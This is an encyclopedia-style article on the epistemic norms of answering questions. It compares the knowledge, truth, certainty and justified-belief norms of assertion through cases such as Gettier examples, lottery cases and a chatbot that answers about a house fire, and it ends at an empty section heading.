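# Epistemic conditions for answering questions: knowledge, belief and understanding

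## Questions, answers, and what knowing, believing and understanding are

Epistemic conditions for answering are the states of mind someone may need to be in to answer a question: knowing the answer, believing it, or understanding the subject. Philosophers disagree about which of these, if any, an answerer needs. The debate grew mostly out of work on assertion, the speech act that puts something forward as true, because people usually answer questions by asserting something. The best-known position is the knowledge norm, the rule that one must assert something only if one knows it. Other philosophers require only truth or good grounds, and some who write about explanation also require understanding. The dispute now also bears on chatbots, which answer many questions well although people disagree about whether they believe, know or understand anything.

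### Questions as sets of answers

Most theories of meaning treat a question as a set of possible answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, they commonly start from Hamblin's idea that a question sets up a choice between propositions, which are what declarative sentences express. Hamblin's theory doesn't give a clear criterion for which propositions belong in the set. Someone might answer "Who is coming for dinner?" with "Paul is", "only Paul and Nina" or "some girls from my class", but the theory includes only the first of these replies.

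Groenendijk and Stokhof (1984), in *On the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers*, gave a stricter account. On their view, a question partitions the ways the world might be, dividing them into cells that do not overlap and together cover every possibility. Suppose the host has invited only Paul and Nina. "Who is coming?" then has four cells: both of them, Paul alone, Nina alone, and nobody (with *n* guests there are 2ⁿ). A complete answer picks out one cell and so settles the question. A partial answer rules out some cells but leaves more than one open, as "Nina isn't" rules out two of the four. People generally want the complete answer. Roberts (2012), in *Information structure in discourse*, traces this to the purpose of conversation, since settling a question becomes the speakers' common goal once they accept it.

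The partition also gives a way to separate having an answer from having a true one, and both from knowing one. Take all the states of the world that a person's beliefs leave open. If they all fall in one cell, she has an answer. If the actual state of the world falls in that cell too, she has a true answer. She knows an answer only if the things she knows, without help from her other beliefs, already narrow the possibilities to one cell. A host who thinks that Nina is in Lisbon, and so expects Paul alone, has a true answer if Nina is in fact at home with a cold. The host does not know it. (The model takes for granted that people believe whatever they know, which some philosophers deny.)

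Partitions suit what linguists call mention-all questions, which require a full list, like "Who came to the party?" They are less suited to mention-some questions, like "Where can I buy an Italian newspaper?", since naming one shop is enough. Haziza, in *Questioning and Addressee Knowledge*, points out an odd case. Suppose Ann knows that shop A sells Italian newspapers and wrongly believes that shops B and C do too. She knows an answer, yet it seems wrong to say that she knows where to buy an Italian newspaper. Naming A would be a good answer, but she might just as easily name B.

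An answer can be false. Most theorists count "Gerald Ford was" as an answer, though a wrong one, to "Who was the President of the USA in 1978?" They treat a reply that rejects the question's assumptions, such as "The USA had no President that year", as a correction. Braun counts far more replies as answers. On his account, any information about the subject answers the question, so "someone over three inches tall" would be a correct but useless answer.

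What counts as an answer to a why-question depends on which alternative the asker has in mind. On van Fraassen's theory, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a why-question has a topic (the house burned down), a contrast class (the things that might have happened instead) and a relation of relevance that fixes what sort of reason the asker wants, such as a cause or a motive. "Faulty wiring" is a good answer to why this house burned down when the one next door did not. It is a poor answer to why the fire destroyed the whole house instead of going out in the kitchen; the dead battery in the smoke alarm may matter more. Kitcher and Salmon objected that van Fraassen puts no limits on relevance, so almost anything could answer almost any why-question. Their objection counts against his theory as a complete account of explanation, but not against the claim that answers depend on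 a contrast.

Skow distinguishes reasons why something happened from reasons why those are reasons. Striking a match is a reason why it lit, and the laws of physics are reasons why striking it was a reason. Similarly, the wiring is a reason why the house burned, and the way a damaged cable heats up and sets fire to the timber around it is a reason why the wiring was a reason. The two-word reply gives only the first kind of reason. Lawler argues, against Skow, that the connecting laws also belong in the answer.

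### Asking to find out, and other reasons for asking

What people want from an answerer depends on why they are asking. Haziza picks out one central kind of asking, in which the asker is trying to settle a question by asking it, as when someone looking for Ann says "Where is Ann?" But a teacher who asks how the Cold War ended usually wants to learn how much the student knows. Someone who asks a friend "Who will win the election?" may only want the friend's opinion, and a parent who asks a child "Which hand is the candy in?" wants a guess. Haziza also describes a detective who asks each suspect "Who stole the cake?" The detective wants to know who stole it, but treats the replies as evidence and doesn't expect any of them to settle the matter.

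In *Interrogatives, inquiries, and exam questions*, Gaszczyk (2023) tries to state the rules specific to exam questions. The asker must have access to the answer, and must not yet know officially whether the other person knows it. The asker need not know the answer, since a game-show host can read it off a sheet. The rules for replying also differ from those of conversation. In conversation, someone can give a date for Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon and add that nobody should rely on it, but in an exam this hedge makes no difference because the answer goes on the record either way. From a correct answer, the examiner learns something about the student but nothing new about Caesar, and Gaszczyk leaves open whether such an answer is an assertion or a speech act of its own kind. The philosophical literature deals mainly with people who ask in order to find out, and a standard that suits their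 questions may not suit exams, where guessing is allowed.

An answer to someone who wants to find out can succeed in one respect and fail in another. It is true if things are as the answerer says, and sincere if the answerer believes it. A neighbour who blames lightning for the fire in good faith, but mistakenly, gives a sincere but false answer. An arsonist who blames the wiring to avoid blame himself, unaware that his match went out and the wiring did start the fire, gives a true but insincere one. An answer is informative if it gives the asker information he lacked, so whether it is informative depends on what he already had. This idea is central to Groenendijk and Stokhof's theory, in which a question signals a gap in the asker's information and a good answer fills it. "The same thing that burned down your barn" is an excellent answer for someone who knows what burned down the barn, and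 nearly useless to anyone else.

### Knowledge, belief and understanding

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) opens with the usual starting point for defining knowledge, which is that someone knows something if and only if it is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it. Justification is whatever makes a belief well founded, such as good evidence. Requiring it rules out lucky guesses. A man who believes for no reason that a coin will land tails does not know that it will, even if it does. In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that the three conditions are not enough. In one of his examples, Smith has strong evidence that his friend Jones owns a Ford. Smith picks a city at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones does not own a Ford and is driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's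 belief is true and justified, but he was merely lucky, and hardly anyone thinks he knows. Philosophers call such examples Gettier cases.

The reliability account replaces justification with a requirement that the belief come from a reliable process, one that mostly produces true beliefs. The believer need not be able to cite evidence or even know that the process is reliable. Beliefs that are true by luck are also a problem for this account. Henry drives through a county full of fake barn fronts and happens to look at the one real barn. His eyesight is reliable and he is right that he sees a barn, yet he seems not to know it.

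To believe something is to take it to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) contrasts two main views of what that involves. On the first, a believer has a representation of the fact stored in the mind, available for reasoning and action. In this sense, a robot might believe that water is H2O if it stored a sentence of machine code with that meaning and used it whenever it was relevant. On the second, to believe something is to be disposed to agree when someone states it, show surprise if it turns out false, and rely on it in making plans. In one imaginary case, Rudolfo, an alien of unknown construction, settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, whatever is going on inside him. A problem for this view is that people can hide their beliefs, as a Muscovite who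 thought Stalin's purges wrong had reason to do in 1937. On either view, a belief can last while the believer thinks about something else. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Eve still believes that birds are cute when she isn't thinking about them.

Understanding involves grasping how things connect. Understanding why means grasping the reasons or causes of a particular fact. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives the example of understanding why a house burnt down. Understanding a subject, which philosophers call objectual understanding, means grasping how the parts of a whole topic relate to each other. Several writers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) tie both kinds to what a person can do. Mechanics who understand engines can make sense of one they have never seen and foresee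 how a change in one part will affect the rest. Hills holds that someone who understands why something is so can draw a range of inferences from the connection, not just repeat that it holds. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding is a kind of knowledge, and Grimm (2006) argues that it is in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*.

### Four senses of "required"

"Must an answerer know the answer?" can mean four different things, and philosophers who seem to disagree are sometimes answering different ones.

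- What does it take to count as answering at all? "Faulty wiring" is an answer to "Why did the house burn down?" even if it is false. "I don't know" is not one, however honest.
- What does it take to answer properly? A colleague who says that the meeting starts at three, when she is only guessing, has answered the question. Her colleagues may still hold it against her, perhaps even if the meeting does start at three.
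- What does the listener need in order to learn? A stranger who reads a departure time aloud from a timetable, without taking in a word of it, can give a blind traveller all he needs, provided that the timetable is right and she reads it correctly.
- What does a good answer show about the answerer? A student who writes the right date for the Rubicon gives the examiner some reason to think she has learned it. The same date, ticked from a list of four, is weaker evidence.

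### Five people and machines with the same answer

Suppose faulty wiring burned down the house, and a neighbour who was away at the time asks five answerers why it burned down. Each replies, "Faulty wiring."

The investigator has examined the remains, traced the fire to a damaged cable and ruled out the other causes. The child got the answer from the investigator and trusts her, but knows little about electricity. The guesser has no information or opinion about the fire and names the first cause that comes to mind. The official reads out the investigator's sound report but is convinced, for no good reason, that somebody set the fire on purpose. The last answerer is a chatbot whose training text included the published report.

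Chatbots run on language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Engineers train it on huge amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. They then train it further, using sample replies and scores for its own attempts, until it answers users' questions instead of continuing their text. The model generates a reply piece by piece, computing each piece from the conversation so far.

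All five replies are true. The table shows how the answerers stand on the other conditions.

| Answerer | Good evidence | Belief | Knowledge | Understanding why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | meets | meets | meets | meets |
| Child | meets | meets | meets | disputed |
| Lucky guesser | lacks | lacks | lacks | lacks |
| Official | meets | lacks | disputed | lacks |
| Chatbot | disputed | disputed | disputed | disputed |

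The child's last entry depends on whether one person can give another understanding by telling them something. Burnyeat thought that understanding does not pass from speaker to hearer in the way knowledge does. Grimm replies with an everyday case in which someone asks why you are late, you say "traffic", and they understand at once. They can do so because they already know how traffic delays people. The point at issue is how much the child would need to know about cables and heat to understand what they are told.

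If the traditional analysis is right, the official cannot know what she does not believe. Her entry reads "disputed" because a few philosophers deny that knowledge requires belief. Colin Radford described Albert, who takes a quiz on English history and thinks he is only guessing. He correctly gives 1603 as the year Queen Elizabeth died, and gets many other answers right, because he once learned them and never forgot them. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date without believing it, and experiments suggest that many ordinary speakers react to such cases as he did. Critics reply that Albert believes it tacitly, or that he is too unsure to know it. The official is a harder case for Radford's side than Albert is, because she holds the opposite view and doesn't merely lack confidence. Albert's example doesn't support the claim that the lucky guesser knows, because the guesser never learned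 anything about the fire.

To judge whether the chatbot believes its answer, someone who takes beliefs to be stored representations will look at what the network stores and how the network uses it. A dispositionalist will look at what the chatbot says and does across many situations, including whether it still says "faulty wiring" when the neighbour challenges it.

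## The view that an answerer must know the answer

Under the knowledge norm, the investigator and the child may both tell the neighbour that faulty wiring burned the house down, but the lucky guesser may not, even though he is right. Williamson (1996) gave the norm its best-known defence. On his account, someone who learned a single fact from another person has the authority to assert it, however little he knows about related questions. G. E. Moore had already noticed that people who assert something imply that they know it, and in 1975 Peter Unger pointed to conversational habits that seem to support Moore's observation.

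### The evidence from conversation

Someone who asks whether dogs bark might be told, "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do." Moore called such sentences absurd. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, they interested him because they are not contradictions. This one would be true if spoken by someone who had never come across a dog. Reversing the halves doesn't remove the absurdity. Moore's explanation was that by asserting something "you imply, though you don't assert, that you know" it, so the speaker implies in one half of the sentence what he denies in the other.

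Williamson derives the absurdity from the norm. A speaker may assert "Dogs bark, and I don't know that they do" only if he knows both halves of it, so he must know that dogs bark. But knowledge is factive, meaning that one can know only what is true, so he can know the second half only if he doesn't know that dogs bark. Nobody can meet both conditions, so nobody can properly say the sentence, even when it is true. The same reasoning covers "Dogs bark, but I don't believe that they do", provided that people believe whatever they know. The speaker also can't cancel the implication that he knows the answer, because adding "but I don't know that" makes the answer bizarre. People can cancel most things they merely imply. For example, "Some of the guests have arrived" suggests that others haven't, but the host can add "in fact, all of them have".

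Unger looked at how people respond to answers. If a colleague says that the meeting starts at three, anyone may ask "How do you know?", although she said nothing about knowing. She can't avoid the question by replying that she never claimed to know. If she says "Well, I think it does", her hearers will think she has replaced her answer with a weaker one. By contrast, "Where did you read that?" is not a fair question to put to just anyone, because people who assert things don't commit themselves to having read them. Someone who asks "How do you know?" politely grants that the colleague knows. "Do you know that?" is ruder because it puts her knowledge in doubt, and "You don't know that!" is ruder still. Turri, in *Evidence and Argument*, adds that she can fully defend herself by truthfully replying that she does know. A critic who said that this reply missed the point would seem obtuse.

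People also use "Do you know what time it is?" to ask for the time, although it is literally a question about the other person. Turri compares it with "Can you pass the salt?" Asking whether someone is able to pass the salt is an indirect way of asking them to pass it, and asking whether someone has the standing to give the time is likewise an indirect request for the time. Refusals are similar. If a cook asks how to convert litres to quarts, "Sorry, I don't know" is a good reply. The cook didn't ask about the speaker, so the reply might seem as irrelevant as "Sorry, Paris is the capital of France." If answering takes knowledge, though, it is relevant because it tells the cook that the speaker isn't entitled to answer.

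Turri finds the same link in the story of Cain. Asked where Abel is, Cain says "I know not" in the King James Bible and "I cannot tell" in the Geneva Bible. Turri thinks the two replies are interchangeable because "can tell" means having the authority to assert. This evidence is weaker than the rest, since "I can't tell" may mean "I can't work it out".

Several of these habits would make sense even if answerers needed only good evidence, because people who don't know something usually lack good evidence for it as well. In a lottery, though, someone can have very strong evidence without knowing. Suppose you hold one of a million tickets, and the organisers have drawn the winner but not announced it. A friend with no inside information tells you flatly, "Your ticket didn't win." He is right, and had a 999,999 in a million chance of being right. Williamson thinks you may still resent it when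 you find out that he was relying only on the odds, because he spoke as if he had some authority on the matter. Adding more tickets wouldn't change this, and the stakes hardly matter. The natural complaint is "But you didn't know that!", though it would have been proper, if unkind, for him to say "Your ticket almost certainly didn't win."

The same problem arises for assertions about subjects other than lotteries. Williamson describes a lottery in which an expert hands out slips of paper. Suppose the expert is the investigator of the house fire, who gives out a million slips. The winning slip says truly whether the wiring caused the fire, and all the others say the opposite. Yours reads "It was not the wiring", and you have no other evidence about the fire. You almost certainly lost, so the wiring almost certainly caused the fire. But if you could properly tell the neighbour that it did,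 you could also work out that your slip lost and properly assert that, which you can't do on the odds alone. Since an expert could run the same lottery on almost any subject, Williamson concludes that high probability alone never entitles anyone to assert anything outright.

This argument may seem to rule out nearly everything people say, since nearly all of it has some chance of being wrong. Williamson replies that relying on a process that occasionally fails differs from relying on evidence about odds. Someone who looks out of the window and says that it is snowing has seen the snow, and doesn't infer it from how often eyesight is right. On his theory, a person's evidence is whatever she knows, so anything she knows has a probability of 1 given her evidence. Opponents who think strong evidence is enough can reject that theory, but they still have to explain why the friend's remark about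 the ticket sounds wrong.

Turri, who has also tested the norm in experiments, thinks it explains all this far better than any rival. He notes that children of two or three already ask "How you know dat?" and use "I don't know" to mean that they can't answer. He argues that the norm should hold because the point of assertion is to pass on knowledge, and nobody can pass on knowledge they lack. From this he draws a stricter rule, that an assertion should *express* the speaker's knowledge. Someone who knows a fact but blurts it out in confusion, or only to embarrass somebody, breaks this stricter rule.

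### Asking only those who know

If answerers need knowledge, one would expect askers to look for people who have it. Haziza argues for the rule that one should ask someone a question only if that person knows the answer. The rule applies only to people trying to settle a question by asking it.

Ann, for instance, has lost her keys at work and has no reason to think that her colleague Bob knows where they are. If she asks him "Where are my keys?", he can fairly reply "Why would I know where they are?" He can't fairly give that kind of reply if she asks "Have you seen my keys?", because he can be expected to know whether he has seen them. If he says that he has, Ann can then ask "Where are they?" The only difference is that she now has reason to think he knows.

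The effect is stronger when both people are aware that the person being asked doesn't know the answer. If Ann asks whether the meeting is today and Bob says he doesn't know, it is absurd for her to ask "So when is it?" If he says that it isn't today, the same question is natural. Ann also can't coherently say "You don't know whether she's coming to the party, but is she coming?", though she could end the sentence with "do you think she's coming?" instead.

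Haziza considers weaker rules that would require Bob to have only a belief about the answer or relevant evidence. Suppose Ann has a lottery ticket and neither of them has heard the result. Bob believes the ticket probably lost and has excellent evidence for it. Even so, if Ann asks "Did my ticket win?", he can object that she knows he doesn't know. "Do you think my ticket won?" avoids the objection. An asker can also soften a question by saying "Is it, do you think, raining?", which suggests that the plain question asks for more than an opinion. "Is it, do you know, raining?" sounds wrong, and Haziza's explanation is that the plain question already asks for knowledge. Answers show a similar pattern. "It's raining, I think" weakens the claim, while "It's raining, I know" sounds oddly redundant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some critics find this explanation of the pattern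 in answers incomplete.

Haziza argues that the rule is more than common sense about getting what one wants, even though there is little point in asking people who don't know. If efficiency were all that mattered, Ann should always ask Bob the direct question, because she saves a step if he knows the answer and he can say "I don't know" if he doesn't. Yet people who are unsure what someone knows prefer to ask indirectly. Politeness might explain some of that preference, but it doesn't explain the pattern with "do you think" and "do you know".

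The hardest cases for Haziza are those in which an asker benefits from asking someone who doesn't know the answer. In one, Ann learns from a third party that Bob has a true but irrational belief about who won the lottery. It seems sensible for her to ask him, and when he says "Carl did", she finds out who won. Haziza says that her question is useful but improper, and compares it to asking a known liar whether Carl won and believing the opposite of what he says. The comparison is a little strained, because Ann takes Bob's answer at face value. The case shows that an answer can give the asker what she needs even if the answerer doesn't know it. Haziza's evidence is about what people take for granted when they ask questions, so it doesn't rule this out.

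Haziza traces the rule to the purpose of inquiry. People who ask in order to find out want to know the answer, and they can get knowledge from a reply only if the speaker has it. Jennifer Lackey denies that the speaker must have this knowledge, citing speakers who assert well-supported claims they don't believe.

### A rule like the rules of a game

Williamson takes the knowledge norm to be a constitutive rule of assertion, by analogy with the rules of a game. Unlike a convention, which people could replace with another, a constitutive rule necessarily governs every performance of the act. A community that dropped the knowledge rule would be performing some other speech act instead of asserting, just as people who changed enough rules of tennis would be playing a different game.

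Someone who breaks such a rule is still performing the act. People who cheat at cards are still playing cards, and people who speak ungrammatical English are still speaking English. The guesser who tells the neighbour "Faulty wiring" has therefore asserted it and answered the question, though improperly. So the norm is a condition on answering *properly* and doesn't determine what counts as an answer. However, Williamson thinks that people who make assertions must have some sense of the difference between keeping the rule and breaking it, though they needn't be able to state it.

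On his account, the rule also distinguishes assertion from similar acts. One may conjecture something that is merely more likely than not, but swearing to something requires better grounds than asserting it does. A quiz contestant who guesses says something without asserting it, so her guess doesn't break the rule.

Breaking the rule is not always serious. Most people who discover that they have said something false about a trivial subject feel no worse than if they had trodden on someone's toes. People gossip and argue in seminars without checking that they know what they say, and Williamson thinks they are breaking the rule where nobody much minds. He argues that the rule still applies there because, even in gossip, it would be cheating to say that Mr Jones won nothing in last week's lottery if one had only the odds to go on. Other considerations sometimes outweigh the rule. For example,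 a man on a platform may shout "That is your train" when he knows only that it probably is, because his friend has seconds to catch it.

Some critics of the game comparison, including Herman Cappelen, suspect that assertion has no special rule and that general norms of cooperation and rationality explain everything people expect of speakers. The conversational evidence supports the claim that answerers ought to know the answer, but it can't settle whether that obligation is part of what assertion is.

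### Good evidence and bad luck

The norm seems harsh on people who do their best and are unlucky. Williamson imagines someone who looks out on a winter day and says there is snow outside, when the white stuff is foam that a film crew put there. Schechter (2017), in *No Need for Excuses*, describes Smith, who knows his neighbourhood's streets well. A driver asks him for the fastest way to Thayer Street, and he gives directions that would be right on any other day. But the first street on the route is closed because of a problem with a water main, and Smith doesn't know this. His answer is false, so he didn't know it, and under the norm he shouldn't have given it, though most people would say he did nothing wrong.

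Schechter also describes a Gettier case, based on one of Bertrand Russell's. Someone asks Jones the time just as he glances at his normally reliable clock, which reads 2:05. He answers "It's 2:05," which is correct, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Jones is right only by luck, so he doesn't know the time, and his answer is improper under the norm too.

The usual reply is that these speakers break the rule but have an excuse. A man who promised to meet a friend at the airport breaks his promise if his car fails on the way, but nobody should blame him. Similarly, the person who mistakes foam for snow reasonably thinks he knows there is snow, so it is reasonable for him to say so, even though he lacks the authority to. On this view, people who say that Smith did nothing wrong are right that he is blameless, but his answer was still improper.

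Some defenders, such as Keith DeRose, distinguish two kinds of propriety. An answer has primary propriety if the speaker knows it, and secondary propriety if he reasonably believes that he does. Lackey objects that this multiplies senses of "proper" for no good reason, and writes that "there is simply no room for acts being secondarily proper or improper." In her view, a speaker is open to criticism exactly when he has broken the norm.

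Lee (2017), in *Knowledge Is (Still) the Norm of Assertion*, has some sympathy with Lackey but thinks that the defence can do without secondary propriety. People can criticise either the act of asserting or what is asserted. The man who mistook foam for snow doesn't deserve reproach for speaking up, but once he learns about the film crew he will want to take back what he said, which suggests that something was wrong with it. This works well for false answers but doesn't help with Jones. If he learns that his clock had stopped but that it really was 2:05, he has nothing to take back. Lee says that someone whose blind guess turns out to be true has no reason to retract it, so whether people retract an answer seems to depend on whether it was true, not on whether they knew it.

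Another objection to the excuse reply is that speakers like Jones owe nobody an apology, so they can't have broken a rule. But people can break rules without owing an apology, as when a basketball player stands too long under the basket. Mikkel Gerken points out that a simple-minded speaker might never have thought about whether he knows things. Such a speaker can't have the excuse that he reasonably believes he knows, yet his answer seems just as good as Jones's. Schechter thinks defenders can meet this objection by choosing a less demanding excuse, such as having evidence that would make it reasonable for the speaker to believe he knows.

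Schechter's own objection is that Jones ought to say that it is 2:05, not merely that he may. If he kept quiet for no reason, people could criticise him. An excuse can explain why someone is blameless for doing something, but not why he should do it. The knowledge norm can't explain why Jones should speak either, because it only forbids assertions, so staying silent never breaks it.

Defenders might add a separate duty of politeness. Schechter replies that "I'm very sorry, I cannot help" would be just as polite as telling the time. He also considers a later proposal of Williamson's, on which one rule gives rise to others. If one ought to keep promises, one ought to be the sort of person who keeps them, and to do what that sort of person would do in each situation. Jones says what a person who asserts only what she knows would say in his place. This may well excuse him, but it doesn't oblige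 him to speak unless defenders add a general duty to be helpful. Schechter doubts that additions of this kind can save the reply. He also warns that the extra duties might explain the conversational evidence too, leaving nothing for the knowledge norm to explain. The dispute is far from settled. Gerken and Petersen, in *Epistemic norms of assertion and action*, describe the same appeal to excuses, made on behalf of a parallel norm for action, as highly controversial.

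The excuse reply is more convincing for Smith than for Jones. The driver ends up at a closed road and has something to complain about, even if she shouldn't blame Smith. The person who asked Jones for the time has the right time and will catch her bus, but neither she nor Jones knows the time. If Turri is right that the point of assertion is to pass on knowledge, Jones's answer has failed at that. Schechter doesn't see why this matters, since Jones's belief is true and fits his evidence, and he would act sensibly on it. The disagreement about Jones therefore depends on whether knowledge gives an asker anything of value that a true answer given on good grounds does not.

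### Whether answering takes certainty

A few philosophers think the knowledge norm is too weak. Stanley (2008), in *Knowledge and Certainty*, points out that "Dogs bark, but I'm not certain that they do" is as odd as Moore's sentence, and that "Are you sure?" is as natural a challenge as "How do you know?" He proposes that speakers should assert only what they are certain of, in two senses. They must have the highest degree of confidence in it and be in a position to know it on the strongest kind of evidence.

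Unger offered a different explanation, that knowing something entails being certain of it, so a speaker who denies being certain also denies knowing. (He also thought that nobody is ever certain of anything, which would make every answer improper.) Stanley argues that knowledge does not entail certainty. It makes sense to say that John knows something but, because he is cautious, is only somewhat certain of it. A student who hesitantly tells an examiner that the Battle of Hastings was in 1066 may well know the date. And after "I know that Bill came to the party", it is pointless to add "In fact, I believe he did", but "In fact, I'm certain that he did" adds something. If Stanley is right, the knowledge norm leaves the oddity of "Dogs bark, but I'm not certain" unexplained.

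Williamson responds that talk of certainty tends to raise the standard for knowledge too. When a speaker keeps the two standards apart, the oddity disappears, and one can properly say that dogs bark and that by Descartes's standards one can't be absolutely certain of it. Stanley objects that this makes the meaning of "know" shift with the context, a view he rejects. Vollet (2022), in *Certainty and Assertion*, likewise holds that "certain" shifts with the context and "know" does not. That may make the certainty norm less severe than it sounds, since everyday answers could meet it wherever the context sets a low standard for certainty. The way people ask for answers still favours knowledge, though. A stranger who wants the time asks "Do you know what time it is?", and would puzzle people by asking "Are you certain what time it is?" instead.

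## The view that truth or good evidence is enough

Knowing an answer requires being right and having good grounds. Critics who find the knowledge norm too strict usually keep one of these requirements and drop the other. If only truth matters, Jones did nothing wrong when he read the correct time off a stopped clock. If good grounds are enough, Smith did nothing wrong when he sent the driver to a closed street.

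### Requiring only truth

Under the truth norm, one may assert something only if it is true. Weiner (2005), in *Must we know what we say?*, argues that this rule, together with the general norms of conversation, fits the way people talk better than the knowledge norm does. In one of his examples, Captain Jack Aubrey, who has long experience of fighting the French navy, has spent the day watching French ships off Mauritius. At two in the afternoon he predicts to his lieutenant, Pullings, "The French will wait until nightfall to attack." He hasn't seen their orders, so he doesn't seem to know this, yet it seems proper for him to say it.

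Benton (2012), in *Assertion, Knowledge, and Predictions*, replies that the usual evidence for the knowledge norm also applies to Aubrey's prediction. It would be absurd for Aubrey to add "but I don't know that they will". Pullings can ask how he knows, and in Weiner's own version of the story Aubrey then retreats to "my prediction is that they will". Benton thinks people let such predictions pass because a decision is urgent and everyone realises that knowledge isn't available.

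Aubrey may even know what he predicts. Ninan (2022), in *Assertion, Evidence, and the Future*, discusses people who can properly say that something will happen but can't properly say later that it did, although their evidence hasn't changed. He proposes that they know beforehand that it will happen, then lose that knowledge simply because time passes.

Lucky answers are a bigger problem for the truth norm. The guesser who blamed the wiring for the house fire was right, so he satisfied the norm. So did the friend who told you flatly that your lottery ticket hadn't won. Weiner explains the lottery case by arguing that you already know the odds, so the friend's remark would be pointless unless he had inside information. The friend therefore falsely implies that he has some.

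Whiting, in *Stick to the Facts*, also defends the truth norm but thinks this explanation fails. Suppose the friend does have inside information that the balls in the lottery machine are weighted against your number. What he implies is now true, but it still seems wrong for him to say flatly that you lost. Weiner similarly treats "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" as a claim followed by a denial of what it implied. But people can usually cancel what they merely imply, so this doesn't explain why the sentence is absurd.

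Whiting's own defence distinguishes between there being a warrant for doing something, which is a fact that makes it permissible, and a person's having that warrant. He assumes that people can act on a fact only if they know it. For example, Pip opens a cupboard because he saw what looked like chocolate inside. He saw toy food, but there is real chocolate hidden at the back. It seems wrong to say that he opened the cupboard because it contained chocolate. Similarly, the answer "faulty wiring" is permissible because it is true, but the guesser doesn't know that it is true and so can't give it for that reason. The same applies to the friend and the lottery ticket. People who ask "How do you know?" are asking whether the speaker has the warrant. Nobody could have it for "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do", because they would have to know both halves.

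He then uses the distinction to argue against the knowledge norm. If knowing something is what warrants asserting it, a speaker has that warrant only if she knows that she knows. "Do you know that you know that?" should then be a normal challenge, but people almost never say it. He also thinks the truth norm is easier to justify, because false answers mislead people, whereas it isn't clear why anyone should be forbidden to say true things they don't know.

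Whiting's account fits the conversational evidence about as well as the knowledge norm does. But the neighbour could fairly complain about the guesser, and it is hard to see what her complaint would be if, as the account implies, he did nothing he shouldn't have. Whiting rejects the principle that people should assert things only when they have the warrant to. If he accepted it, he could explain her complaint, but the knowledge norm would then follow from the truth norm.

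### Requiring only good grounds

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Kvanvig's rule is that speakers must have a justified belief in what they assert. Neither Smith nor Jones breaks this rule. It also rules out the friend's remark about the lottery if the justification must be the kind that knowledge requires, since the odds alone don't provide that. Someone with such good justification for believing that dogs bark will rarely have equally good justification for believing that he doesn't know it.

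The rule's weakness is its treatment of false answers. If the man who mistook a film crew's foam for snow fully met the standard, it is puzzling that he would want to take back what he said. Coffman proposes a variant that requires speakers to have a belief that would be knowledge if it were true. This variant permits Smith's answer and forbids Jones's, the opposite of what the truth norm implies. The table compares the rules, taking "justified" in the demanding sense.

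| Rule | Smith's directions | Jones's time | Friend's lottery remark | Lucky guess about the fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | forbids | forbids | forbids | forbids |
| Truth | forbids | permits | permits | permits |
| Justified belief | permits | permits | forbids | forbids |
| Would-be knowledge | permits | forbids | forbids | forbids |

Igor Douven requires slightly less than Kvanvig. He holds that a speaker should assert only what is rationally credible to her, meaning what it would be rational for her to believe, even if she doesn't actually believe it. (Lackey's reasonable-to-believe norm is similar.) Douven argues from a principle everyone accepts, that one should do only what it is rational to do. It follows that one should assert only what it is rational to assert. Since he regards belief as assertion to oneself, he concludes that one should assert only what it is rational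 to believe.

Simion, in *Assertion, Knowledge and Rational Credibility*, objects that Douven wants "rational to believe" in this argument to mean having the kind of justification that knowledge requires, but hasn't shown that it does. Williamson holds that it is rational to believe only what one knows, and with that premise the same steps lead to the knowledge norm. Simion also mentions Kelp's case, in which someone offers you a million true beliefs if you assert that two plus two is five. If the goal is to have many true beliefs and few false ones, asserting it looks rational, though you have no justification for believing it.

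As for the lottery, Douven denies that the odds make it rational to believe that a ticket lost. (If they did, one could rationally believe it of every ticket, although one of them won.) Whether he is right depends on what counts as belief. Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, observe that "I think Miriam will lose, but I don't know she'll lose" is a sensible thing to say about someone with one lottery ticket. The odds are therefore enough for belief in the everyday sense of "think", so Douven needs a stricter sense. He explains why hearers ask "How do you know?" by pointing out that people usually know what they assert, so hearers assume they do. Simion finds this fairly plausible. But Douven admitted in 2006 that the knowledge norm better explains why it is odd to say "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do." He could match that explanation by showing that nobody can rationally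 believe the whole sentence. Mandelkern and Dorst think people can, again in the everyday sense of belief.

### Reasons and shifting standards

Gerken's norm, which he applies to a central kind of assertion, requires speakers to be able to give reasons for believing what they say. How good the reasons must be depends on the context. The child who repeats the investigator's finding can say "the investigator told me", which should satisfy a neighbour but might not satisfy an insurance company. The norm fits the question "How do you know?", which often seems to be just a request for reasons. The lottery case is harder for Gerken to explain, because the friend can state his reasons exactly. Gerken would have to say that odds are the wrong sort of reason in that context. It is also not obvious why being able to give reasons should stop a speaker from adding "but I don't know".

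On Sanford Goldberg's account, the whole standard varies with what the people in a conversation can reasonably take for granted between them, including what they need to find out and how good the available information is likely to be. Knowledge may be the default, but reasonable belief may be enough in a philosophy seminar, where people rarely expect knowledge, and in some situations speakers may need certainty. This fits Aubrey's case, since both men realise that nobody on board can do better than an experienced judgement. It could also explain the lottery case. The organisers have already drawn the winner, so better information than the odds exists, and you may expect a flat answer to be based on it.

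But if the standard for asserting something sometimes dropped below knowledge, people in those situations could assert it and add "but I don't know" without absurdity, and they can't. Keith DeRose's version of the knowledge norm avoids this problem. He agrees that the standard for assertion shifts, but thinks the standard for counting as knowing shifts with it. So a speaker in a relaxed conversation who meets the standard for saying something also counts, in that conversation, as knowing it.

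### Telling people something new

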